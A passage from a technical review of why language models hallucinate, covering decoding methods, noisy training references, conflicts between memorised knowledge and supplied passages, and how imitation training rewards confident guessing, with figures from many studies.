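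Repetition is more of a problem for the comparison itself. When the 530-billion-parameter model was given a prompt saying that San Francisco is the location of a bridge, greedy decoding produced repeated statements that the bridge is located in San Francisco. These contain no false entities but add no information, so some of greedy decoding's advantage probably comes from output that contains fewer claims. The researchers' second measure, the share of continuations that a classifier judged to follow from retrieved Wikipedia sentences, has the same problem, since restating a true prompt would pass. That share rose from 11.8% with top-p to 31.9% with greedy decoding.

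The measures track human judgement to some extent. One of the researchers fact-checked 200 continuations, and entity error had a correlation of −0.77 with those verdicts. The correlation weakened to −0.46 when they took a majority vote with two crowdworkers.

### The errors that remain under greedy decoding

Lee and colleagues read through the largest model's greedy output and found two notable kinds of error. In an entity mix-up, the model substitutes a similar name. For example, it attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar fiction, instead of to its author, Nicholas Sparks. The other kind is the fabricated fact, and their example is "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister."

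They attribute both errors to wrong associations between things that appear in similar contexts in the training text, which they find unsurprising in models trained to predict the next token rather than to get facts right. This explanation fits both views. The mix-up looks like a fault in what the model stored, and more or better data about Nicholas Sparks should make it rarer. More data is less likely to fix the invented father, because no training set covers every minor figure's parents. The model could also have avoided that error by writing about something else.

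Greedy decoding also hides the model's confidence, because it picks the most likely token whether that token has a probability of 0.95 or 0.05. The two examples show that a model can fabricate a fact without random sampling. Lee and colleagues do not report the token probabilities, so the examples do not show whether the model had a usable signal that it lacked the facts.

### Reducing randomness only where it does harm

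Lee and colleagues also tried to keep the variety of sampling without so many of its errors. The start of a sentence can go almost anywhere without being false, they reasoned, but by the time the model has written "Samuel Witwer's father is", few continuations are true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the nucleus as a sentence proceeds. For the $t$-th token of a sentence, it uses

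$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\},$$

where λ sets how fast p decays and ω sets a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the first token gets a nucleus of 0.9, the second 0.81 and the third 0.73. The floor takes over at the twelfth token, and the next sentence starts again at 0.9.

With these settings, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's entity error on true prompts was 42.1%, which closes about four-fifths of the gap between top-p (52.4%) and greedy decoding (39.9%). But diversity, measured as the share of distinct four-token sequences across ten continuations, fell from 0.88 to 0.55, compared with 0.05 for greedy decoding. Repetition rose from 0.2% to 7.1%, compared with 33.1% for greedy decoding. A faster decay and a lower floor (λ = 0.5, ω = 0.2) reduced the error to 39.3%, but diversity fell to 0.38 and repetition rose to 16.1%. Lowering p throughout the text gave a worse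 trade-off.

Position in the sentence is a crude guide to the risk of hallucination. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *REAL Sampling*, point out that a model's probabilities can be just as spread out when it does not know who wrote a film as when it is choosing how to begin a new sentence. Sampling should be less random only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, they compared models of different sizes from one family. Uncertainty probably comes from ignorance if it shrinks as models grow, and from a real choice if it persists. They trained a model of 70 million parameters to predict from the context how much the uncertainty would shrink, and used its predictions to lower p where ignorance seemed likely.

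On Lee and colleagues' prompts, this method made a 6.9-billion-parameter model more factual at the same level of diversity. Human raters, however, preferred its factuality in 26% of comparisons and that of top-p in 20.5%, which was not a significant difference. When Chang and colleagues added contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that a large model finds much likelier than a small one does, the text became more factual than greedy output on the automatic measures. Good decoding can therefore do more than remove randomness. But the extra information came partly from other models, so the result does not show that the model writing the text could distinguish not knowing a fact from having several acceptable ways to continue.

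### Temperature and decoding in newer models

Recent experiments give mixed results that depend heavily on the task. In summarisation, random sampling still makes output much less faithful to the source. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) compares decoding methods using AlignScore, an automatic score for how well a source supports a text. On the news dataset XSum, a DeepSeek model scored 82.5 with beam search, 80.5 with greedy decoding and about 60 with random sampling. The order was the same for a LLaMA model. Beam search scored highest in every comparison, whereas wider beams had increased hallucination in Wang and Sennrich's translation models. Reducing randomness does not always reduce hallucination, because searching for the most probable text helps only if the model gives faithful text the highest probability.

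Sampling affects short answers less. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores for answering from a supplied text changed by at most 0.02 across temperatures from 0 to 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose similarity to the reference answers on one dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.47. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that a small model answering questions about images hallucinated 34% of the time with greedy decoding and 36% with top-p sampling.

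Questions without a source text are closest to the birth-year example. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as temperature rose in every model tested, and that small models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases. But each model was tested only on questions it had already answered correctly. Accuracy therefore had almost no room to rise, and the test left out questions that a model first got wrong but might have guessed correctly at a higher temperature.

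The results of the largest of these experiments lean mildly towards low temperatures, although its paper concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models at four temperatures on documents generated from a database, so that every correct answer was known in advance. Some questions asked about people or things that the documents never mention, so any specific answer to those was a fabrication. Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, reports that a temperature above 0 gave the least fabrication in 53% of 90 test configurations. But that figure combines three temperatures. If temperature made no difference, one of those three would give the least fabrication about 75% of the time, and a temperature of 0 would do so about 25% of the time. A temperature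 of 0 actually did so 47% of the time, nearly twice as often as expected by chance.

Greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) can still make these models generate text endlessly. With documents of 128,000 tokens or more, this happened up to 48 times as often as at a temperature of 1.

Temperature mattered much less than the choice of model. At the shortest document length, the median model's overall accuracy varied by only about two points between its best and worst temperatures. With each model at its best temperature, fabrication rates ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78% for a small Granite model. Llama 3.1 70B found about 90% of the facts it was asked for when they were in a document, but it invented answers to about half of the questions the document didn't answer. Fabrication rates differed more between model families than between sizes within a family, which Roig takes as a sign that resistance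 to fabrication comes largely from training.

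## Do models learn to fabricate from noisy reference texts?

If resistance to fabrication comes largely from training, as Roig suggests, the training text may be a cause of fabrication. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, give an example from Gigaword, a dataset that pairs news text with headlines. The text reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system. The headline adds that businesses can get it on Thursday, although the text mentions no day. Kang and Hashimoto sorted 300 Gigaword headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text.

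A reference like this one is noisy even if it is true. The journalist knew the day, but the article doesn't give it, so a model trained on the pair is trained to produce a detail that isn't in its input. When it later writes a headline for another article, it may again add a day that the article doesn't give, and that day could be wrong.

### Why log loss covers bad references

The maximum-likelihood loss, or log loss, pushes a model towards such guesses. Suppose that 35% of headlines name a day that the article leaves out, and that nothing in the articles shows which headlines will do so. If a model adds a day with probability $q$, its expected loss on that choice is

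$$-0.35 \ln q - 0.65 \ln(1-q).$$

The loss is lowest, at about 0.65, when $q$ is 0.35. A model that adds a day only 1% of the time has a loss of about 1.62, and a model that never adds one has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to real headlines that include one. Training therefore rewards the model for adding a day as often as journalists do. If all seven days are equally likely, the day it adds will be wrong six times out of seven, even though the references it learned from were true.

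### What summarisers learned from BBC journalists

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) compared models' summaries with the reference summaries in XSum, a set of 226,711 BBC articles. Each reference is the article's introductory sentence, which often contains details the rest of the article leaves out. For instance, the reference for a story about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London puts the election in 2016, a year the rest of the article never gives.

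For each of 500 articles, three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in the journalist's sentence and in summaries by four models. The table counts a summary if all three marked at least one word in common. Extrinsic content is material that isn't in the article, and intrinsic content misrepresents something in the article.

| Writer | Any unsupported content | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithful or true |
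|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% | not checked |
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Convolutional network | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% | 26.9% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% | 25.3% |
| Transformer with pretraining | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% | 34.7% |

The models' totals are all within four points of the journalists' total, as expected if the models had learned from the references how often to add material. The intrinsic errors need another explanation, because the models made them more than twice as often as the journalists did. Maynez and colleagues attribute them to poor understanding of the document.

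The journalists' additions were presumably true, so the annotators did not check them. But over 90% of the hallucinations from even the best model were false. The models had learned to add details without having the journalists' knowledge.

Pretraining supplied some of that knowledge. One of the two transformers started training on XSum with random weights, and the other with weights from BERT, a Google model pretrained on a large body of text. The pretrained model wrote fewer summaries with unsupported content, and its share of summaries that were faithful or at least true was about nine percentage points higher. But it added material that wasn't in the article to nearly two-thirds of its summaries, and training on the references still rewarded this.

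### Ignoring the references that a model predicts worst

Kang and Hashimoto's repair depends on unsupported details being hard to predict. In their Gigaword sample, headlines that added facts had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Ignoring the examples with the highest loss should therefore remove many of the bad references. Their method, loss truncation, has three steps:

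1. Train on all the data with the ordinary loss for a while, because early losses don't yet separate good references from bad ones.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cutoff above which the worst fraction $c$ of them lies.
3. In each new batch, set the loss of every example above the cutoff to zero, so that it no longer affects the weights.

They justify this with a bound on total variation distance, which measures how well the best possible classifier could tell the model's text from human text. It is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it is always right, so no single reference can make it infinite. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of human references, $p_t$ is what remains after removing a fraction $c$, and $\hat p$ is the model, then

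$$|\hat p - p_{\text{ref}}|_{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat p) + 2c + c^2.$$

The KL term is the model's log loss on the remaining references minus the lowest loss any model could reach. So if $c$ is small, a model that fits those references well must stay fairly close to human text overall. But once $c$ exceeds about 0.41, the right-hand side is above 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Kang and Hashimoto report using $c = 0.6$ for Gigaword, so the evidence for the method there is empirical.

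Crowdworkers rated how much of the information in each headline appeared in the article. The new method averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for beam search on an ordinary model, 2.96 for plain sampling and 3.63 for the human headlines. A third of human headlines add facts that aren't in the article, which makes the model's higher score less surprising. Besides truncation, the new method generated many candidate headlines and chose one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. The ordinary model's outputs didn't go through this selection, so the ratings don't show how much of the improvement came from truncation alone.

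Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested truncation without that step. They counted an output as hallucinated if it contained a name, date, number or, in medical text, a condition that was missing from the source. On summaries of medical reviews, truncation reduced the rate from 69.3% to 42.7%. On XSum, the rate fell only from 76.9% to 72.6%, because noisy and clean references had nearly the same loss and no cutoff could separate them well.

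Flores and Cohan then removed every XSum training example with an unsupported entity, nearly half of the set, and the model still hallucinated 69.3% of the time. But they had started from a version of the BART model that had already trained on XSum. It had probably learned to add details before the cleaning began, so the result isn't strong evidence against noisy references as the main cause.

Their results on the CNN/DailyMail news dataset are also hard to interpret. Deleting unsupported sentences from the references cut hallucination from 68.1% to 32.0%, whereas discarding the affected examples reduced it only to 66.7%. Both methods removed unsupported entities from the references, but deleting sentences also made the references shorter, and a model that writes shorter summaries has fewer chances to include an unsupported entity.

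### A dataset with corrected references

Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) built *ToTTo*, a dataset whose references people corrected before any training. Each of its 120,761 training examples consists of a Wikipedia table with certain cells highlighted and one sentence about those cells. Annotators took a real Wikipedia sentence and deleted whatever the table did not support. For example, they cut an opening clause about an under-23 title from a sentence about the German sprinter Gabriele Becker.

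Human evaluators rated 93.6% of the references as faithful, but only 76.2% and 73.6% of the sentences from the two best models. One model wrote that Western Province won a 1939 rugby match 17–6, although according to the reference it lost by that score. Parikh and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty generating faithful text even when their references are faithful.

Training on corrected references does not undo what a model learned earlier, though. The lower-scoring model was pretrained on Wikipedia, including the uncorrected versions of the test sentences, while the other was pretrained only on books. On tables unlike those in the training set, the Wikipedia model's output was faithful 66.6% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the other model.

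ToTTo's inputs also had faults. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, examined texts about elections and traced many errors to badly chosen cells or badly structured tables. In one example, the highlighted cells paired the name of the Democratic winner, Eleanor Holmes Norton, with her Republican opponent's vote share, 7.54%. Llama 2 wrote that Norton had won with 7.54% and that her opponent had received 22.38%, a figure that appears nowhere in the table. Given the right cells, it reported both results correctly.

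Correcting such inputs reduced factual errors by 52% to 76%, depending on the model. The researchers had selected difficult cases, so these percentages don't apply to the whole dataset. They still support the defect view, because many of the errors on a supposedly clean dataset came from its data. The invented 22.38% is harder to attribute to the table, since the model could have left out the opponent's share.

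### Chatbots that exceed their training data

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, directly compared training data with the output of models trained on it. Their main dataset, Wizard of Wikipedia, contains conversations in which one speaker receives a short passage on the topic. Two linguists judged whether the passage fully supported each of 200 human replies. They then judged replies from three models fine-tuned on the dataset: GPT-2; DoHA, which attends to the passage and the conversation separately; and CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with control tokens that steer it towards objective, supported replies.

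| Writer | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total unsupported | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

An uncooperative reply is supported by the passage but doesn't fit the conversation. CTRL often copied large parts of the passage regardless of what the other speaker had said, so its low rate of unsupported replies overstates its improvement. It still wrote more replies than GPT-2 that were both supported and cooperative. On two other datasets, control tokens reduced the rate of unsupported replies only to about the human level.

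If a model had learned the training data perfectly and sampled its replies from what it had learned, about 62% of them would be unsupported. GPT-2 exceeded that by 19 points, and it exceeded the human rate by about 15 points on each of the other datasets. The references cannot be the whole cause of an excess over the references. (DoHA's excess on Wizard of Wikipedia is small enough to be chance with 200 replies per writer.)

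Dziri and colleagues did not establish what caused the rest. They suggest exposure bias, random sampling, biases from pretraining, and the sensitivity of maximum-likelihood training to noise as possible causes, and leave separating them to later work.

Decoding could have caused some of the excess, because cutting off unlikely tokens can make a common pattern in the data even more common. This effect has little to do with added randomness. The models used nucleus sampling with p = 0.6. Suppose a model has learned that 62% of replies open with an opinion and 38% with a fact from the passage, and that a single token decides between them. The nucleus then contains only the opinion token, because its probability already exceeds 0.6, so the model always opens with an opinion.

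CTRL's result bears more directly on the alignment view. It learned from the same noisy replies as GPT-2, yet on Wizard of Wikipedia it stayed within the passage much more often than the human speakers did. GPT-2 could evidently produce such replies once training had labelled which replies stayed within the passage and someone asked for that kind. By the Codex paper's test, at least some of GPT-2's unsupported replies would count as misaligned if users wanted replies based on the passage.

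### Is it a mistake to copy a noisy reference?

A model that adds a day to 35% of its headlines is doing what log loss rewards. A dataset's builders may well consider the headlines defective, because they wanted summaries and used headlines as a substitute. Under Kenton and colleagues' broad classification, the headlines are also an alignment problem. Better references would be the remedy on either view, so fixing the problem by cleaning the data would not show which view is right.

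The intrinsic errors on XSum and the wrong rugby result are more informative because the references do not contain them. They look like ordinary misreadings of the source, and better models should make fewer of them. But a model that imitated BBC introductions better would still add unsupported details, though more of them might be true.

Whether the additions are a problem depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues accept additions to a summary if they are true and improve it. In Wizard of Wikipedia, about half of the unsupported human replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences, which are normal in conversation. A person who writes about a childhood holiday is reporting a memory, but a model trained on that reply may claim a similar holiday without having had one. Calling the human reply noise is therefore a bit misleading, because it was well founded when the person wrote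 it.

### Training on accurate text

Open-ended writing has no source to check a reference against, so the nearest equivalent to cleaning is to train on accurate text. Lee and colleagues tried this by continuing to train their 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia alone. With top-p sampling at 0.9, its entity error on true prompts barely changed, from 52.4% to 52.5%.

Lee and colleagues blame the way training splits documents into chunks. A sentence from Barack Obama's page, such as one saying he previously served as a senator from Illinois, may reach the model with only "He" as its subject, so the model can connect the fact with the wrong person. When the researchers put the article's title before each sentence, the error fell to 34.4%. It fell to 31.6% when they also ignored the loss on the first half of each sentence, where a wrong word matters less for accuracy.

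The training text contained the same facts with and without the titles, so this is good evidence for a fixable fault in how those facts were presented to the model. It is weaker evidence that more of the model's claims became true, because adding titles alone raised the share of continuations that a classifier judged to follow from Wikipedia only from 2.9% to 4.2%. The model may mostly have learned to choose names from the right article.

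More recent work on cleaning training data has mixed results. *OVFact* (2025) filters the training data of an image-captioning model by removing captions that mention objects not in the picture. In the paper's examples, a model trained on a fifth of the original data wrote more accurate captions without leaving out more detail. This is a favourable case for cleaning because the picture contains everything a caption needs.

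*PretrainRL* (2026) argues that the deeper cause of false statements about the world is next-token prediction on a corpus that covers some facts much more often than others, not noisy data. It proposes adding reinforcement learning during pretraining. The alternative, changing the corpus, could introduce new biases.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests the effect of accurate references more directly. Three older open models of about 7 billion parameters were fine-tuned to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. Some versions were trained on Wikipedia text and others on the model's own answers with doubtful claims filtered out. One filter checked claims against Wikipedia, and the other used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether a claim is true. The table shows the percentage of claims in Mistral 7B's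 biographies that Wikipedia supported.

| Fine-tuning text | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 66.9% |
| The model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% |
| The model's own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% |

All the fine-tuned versions wrote far shorter biographies than the original, with about 10 to 13 claims instead of 63, and declined to answer more than a quarter of the time. These two changes could account for much of the improvement over the original model. The comparison among the fine-tuned versions is fairer because their training texts contained equal numbers of claims. Wikipedia was the most accurate of these texts, yet it helped less than the model's own filtered writing. Training on accurate plot summaries even lowered the share of Llama 2's claims about plots that were supported, from 47.4% to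 25.8%.

The likely reason is that much of the accurate text was unfamiliar to the models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning and may hallucinate more about facts they already knew once they have learned the new ones. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) therefore selects instruction data partly by how well it matches what the model already knows, since expert answers may contain much that is new to the model. By that standard, whether an accurate answer is a good reference depends on the model being trained.

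## Does memorised knowledge override the text the model is given?

What a model already knows affects how it uses the text it is given, as well as how it learns. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917 and changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". A model given the altered passage and asked whom the US fought in the First World War still answered "Germany".

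The answer is true, but the passage doesn't support it, so it is a hallucination as Ji and colleagues define the term for tasks with a source. Longpre and colleagues call this situation a knowledge conflict. It matters most in systems that retrieve documents for a model to answer from. People build such systems partly because facts change after training, and a model that repeats its old answer defeats that purpose.

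### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues created conflicts automatically. Their software picked out questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. It then replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another answer of the same kind from the same dataset. In one altered passage, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. The researchers tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly from the original passage, and computed the memorisation ratio

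$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model still gave the original answer and $p_s$ is how often it gave the substitute. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, cite one of these results as 17% original answers and 47% substitutes, which makes the ratio 27%. The other 36% of answers matched neither, and the ratio leaves them out.

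Most of the experiments used Google's T5 model, fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on questions in the training set and on test questions whose answers also appeared there.

This doesn't show that larger models rely less on the passage, because the small ones may have had little stored knowledge. A model can answer correctly from the original passage without having memorised anything. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) checked for this in a similar experiment by also asking their questions with no conflicting statement. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of a single book in the test, so their near-zero rate of memorised answers about authors came from a lack of stored knowledge rather than from following the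 text.

Much of what T5 had memorised also seems to have come from fine-tuning. In one T5 model, the ratio was 29.5% on training questions but 1.5% on test questions whose answers never appeared in the training set.

### How training taught the model to ignore passages

During fine-tuning, a retriever supplied one passage for each question, and the passage often lacked the answer. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt this setup, only 48.5% of the passages contained the answer. When the answer was missing, T5 could lower its loss only by producing it without help from the passage. The Gigaword headlines that name a day the article doesn't give have the same mismatch. Training on such examples should teach a model that passages are unreliable. Consistent with this, the ratio rose when Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on less relevant passages, and it fell when every training passage contained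 the answer.

As a remedy, they added altered passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer. The added passages were about a quarter the size of the original training set. The table shows the memorisation ratio and the accuracy on unaltered passages, before and after the passages were added.

| Questions | Ratio before | Ratio after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
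| Training set | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| Test set, answers seen in training | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| Test set, answers not seen in training | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| NewsQA, a different dataset | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

Accuracy fell only on the training questions, where the model had benefited from reciting memorised answers. On other questions, it got better at reading the text it was given. The researchers changed the data but kept the training objective, so the result is strong evidence for the defect view.

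### Is the problem common outside these tests?

Chen and colleagues objected that real systems of the time gave a model many passages, not one. They repeated the experiment with a T5-based system that could read up to 100 passages at once, and altered the answer in all of them. When the model was trained and tested with one passage, the memorisation ratio was 14.1% on Natural Questions and 34.8% on TriviaQA, a quiz dataset. When it was trained and tested with 100, the ratios were 3.6% and 8.5%.

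The low ratio seems to come more from training than from a hundred altered passages outweighing the model's memory. Given a single altered passage, the model trained on 100 passages had a ratio of 1.5% on Natural Questions and 13.3% on TriviaQA, far below the ratio of the model trained on one. During training, the 100 passages nearly always contained the answer, so the model had learned to look for it there.

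These models can have low ratios without reading carefully. They kept giving an answer with high confidence after the researchers had edited the passages so that they no longer supported it, for instance by adding "did not" to a sentence about the Buffalo Bills winning their division. When only some of the passages were altered, the models tended to give the answer that matched their memory. Such conflicts between sources are common in practice. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found that Google returned conflicting answers to about 25% of unambiguous questions.

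Another objection is that substitution tests reverse the usual situation. In the Taiwan example, the model's memory is right and the passage is wrong, whereas people normally supply a document to correct or update a model. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) therefore started from questions that models got wrong without a document. One model, for example, answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873. The researchers then supplied a real passage stating that it was cholera. Across six datasets, three open models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of such cases. Longpre and colleagues had found that models kept the original answer up to 20% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on NewsQA.

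Part of this difference probably comes from the choice of questions. When a model answers wrongly without a document, it is often guessing, and a guess should be easier to override than a well-learned fact. Even so, the result is more relevant to anyone who wants to use a trusted document to correct a model.

The remaining failures were more likely when the model's wrong answer also appeared in the passage. Asked who headlined a Super Bowl halftime show, a model answered "Beyoncé" although the passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. Kortukov and colleagues tested this by adding the wrong answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". Llama 2 7B then kept 12.0% of its wrong answers on one dataset, up from 0.4%. When they instead removed the wrong answer from passages that contained it, the models kept it less often but mostly gave a different wrong answer,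 which suggests that they had trouble reading those passages anyway.

### Current models

Newer models readily follow a text that contradicts what they have memorised, at least when nothing else in the prompt supports their stored answer. In the single-author preprint *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, each preceded by one sentence stating a wrong answer. In a second version, the model answered the question first and then saw the sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. In a third version, run on 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer from the sentence. The first two columns cover the 150 best-known subjects, and the last covers both well-known and obscure ones.

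| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, they followed the sentence essentially every time. What the user asks for therefore matters more than how well the model knows the fact, at least for the three closed models. The rates overstate how often a text displaced correct knowledge, since the models answered only 40% to 62% of all the questions correctly without the sentence. DeepSeek's 43.4% needs care too, because about a quarter of its responses in that version matched neither answer. (The preprint also misreports Longpre and colleagues' result. It gives 47% as the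 share of answers that ignored the passage, but that was the share that followed it.)

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that a model followed instructions less reliably when they used whole passages and multiple-choice questions. When they told GPT-5.2 to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage contradicted its memorised knowledge in an implausible way than if the two agreed. One such passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a massive dance party. When they told it to use only its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. GPT-5.2 thus made errors under both instructions, but the 33.7% figure may overstate the problem. The questions came from datasets in which more than one answer is acceptable, so a plausible passage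 may have given the model a good reason to change its answer.

Small changes to a prompt can also reverse the result. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", each followed by a question about the same fact. Changing only the form of the question altered how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points, so a single memorisation rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves in general. Training after pretraining had no consistent effect. Compared with their base versions, Qwen3 models gave memorised answers 12.7 points less often on average, whereas the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 gave them 20.9 points more often.

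Larger models gave memorised answers more often in these tests, as in Longpre and colleagues' work. But Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, an overview of her group's research, reports that larger models are on average better at using context. These findings are compatible, because a larger model can both store more facts and read better. Augenstein also reports that conflicts are rare in text that real systems retrieve, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject the text they are given.

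### Why both views can claim this cause

Answering "Germany" is almost the opposite of inventing a birthday. The model that invented Kalai's birthday had no source text and apparently no stored date, so it made a claim without knowing the answer. In the "Germany" case, the model had two candidate answers and gave the true one when its task was to report the other. It failed to follow the text, and fixing that failure completely would not prevent any invented birthdays. Overriding the text produces a false answer only when the stored answer is wrong or out of date, as with Tesla's malaria.

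But conflicts can also lead the model to invent an answer. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute, and in 19 of them the model had made something up. In one case, they had changed a passage to say "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile". The model had correctly answered "The Crazy Chicken" from the original passage, but now answered "the oiled bird".

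The defect view explains this cause of hallucination well. T5 learned to rely on memorised knowledge because its training data contained bad passages, and training on better examples nearly eliminated this reliance without any change to the objective.

Proponents of the alignment view can point out that the model was given the answer and did not use it. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on altered passages and on empty or irrelevant ones, for which the correct response was "unanswerable". Accuracy on altered passages rose from 66.8% to 85.0%. Another version gave two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. When a passage named the actor Freddie Highmore as the first person on the moon, this version gave "Freddie Highmore" as the passage's answer and "Neil Armstrong" as the answer from memory.

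Fine-tuning brought out this ability, which satisfies one condition of the Codex test for misalignment. The other condition is that the model can tell which answer the user wants. The evidence that the original T5 met this condition is weak, because its prompt contained no instruction to prefer the passage and its training had often rewarded ignoring passages. GPT-5.2 is a better candidate for misalignment, because Sun and colleagues told it explicitly which source to use.

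Without such an instruction, it isn't obvious that the passage should override the model's memory. Someone who asks whom the US fought in the First World War probably wants to hear "Germany", even if a faulty document says otherwise. Longpre and colleagues noticed that when they replaced a date or number in the passage with a name, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time, so memory gave some protection against nonsense. Training a model to follow every passage would make it more faithful to its sources, but it would also remove that protection and make the model easier to mislead.

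Giving both answers avoids this trade-off but does not solve the birthday problem. Neeman and colleagues' two-answer model learned to write "unanswerable" 99% of the time when an irrelevant passage held no answer. But its training examples never used "unanswerable" as the answer from memory, so the model still had to answer from memory when it had no passage to read, and it was right only 31% of the time.

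## Does imitation training teach a model to assert what it does not know?

Neeman and colleagues taught their two-answer model how to answer from memory but not when to avoid doing so. On the alignment view, most language models have this problem because they learn from text by people who mostly knew what they were writing about.

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, set out the argument about behaviour cloning in 2021. Behaviour cloning trains a model by maximum likelihood to reproduce what human demonstrators did or wrote, and supervised fine-tuning is one form of it. Gao thought that prompting a pretrained model to do a task is also behaviour cloning in effect, because the model imitates whatever resembles a demonstration in its training text.

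### How a model copies confidence

A biographer who writes that a politician was born in 1948 has usually looked it up. The training text contains the sentence but not the search. A model that learns to match such sentences will state birth years as often and as flatly as biographers do, even for people whose birth years it lacks. It has to fill each gap from its prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible years on the basis of what little it has learned. Gao's argument rests on a standard identity:

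$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $x$ is the text and $h$ is what the writer knew that is not available to the model. Each thing the writer might have known contributes its probability times the chance that someone who knew it would write this text, and $P(x)$ is the sum of these contributions. Sampling from $P(x)$ is therefore equivalent to guessing $h$ at random from the prior and then writing as if the guess were an observed fact.

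In the earlier birth-year example, the model gave three years probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose its demonstrators always know the year and never write "I don't know". The model then states one of the three years in the demonstrators' confident wording. If it samples its answer, it is right 34% of the time. Its expected log loss is about 1.09. If it put half of its probability on "I don't know", the loss would rise to about 1.78, so training lowers the probability of that answer.

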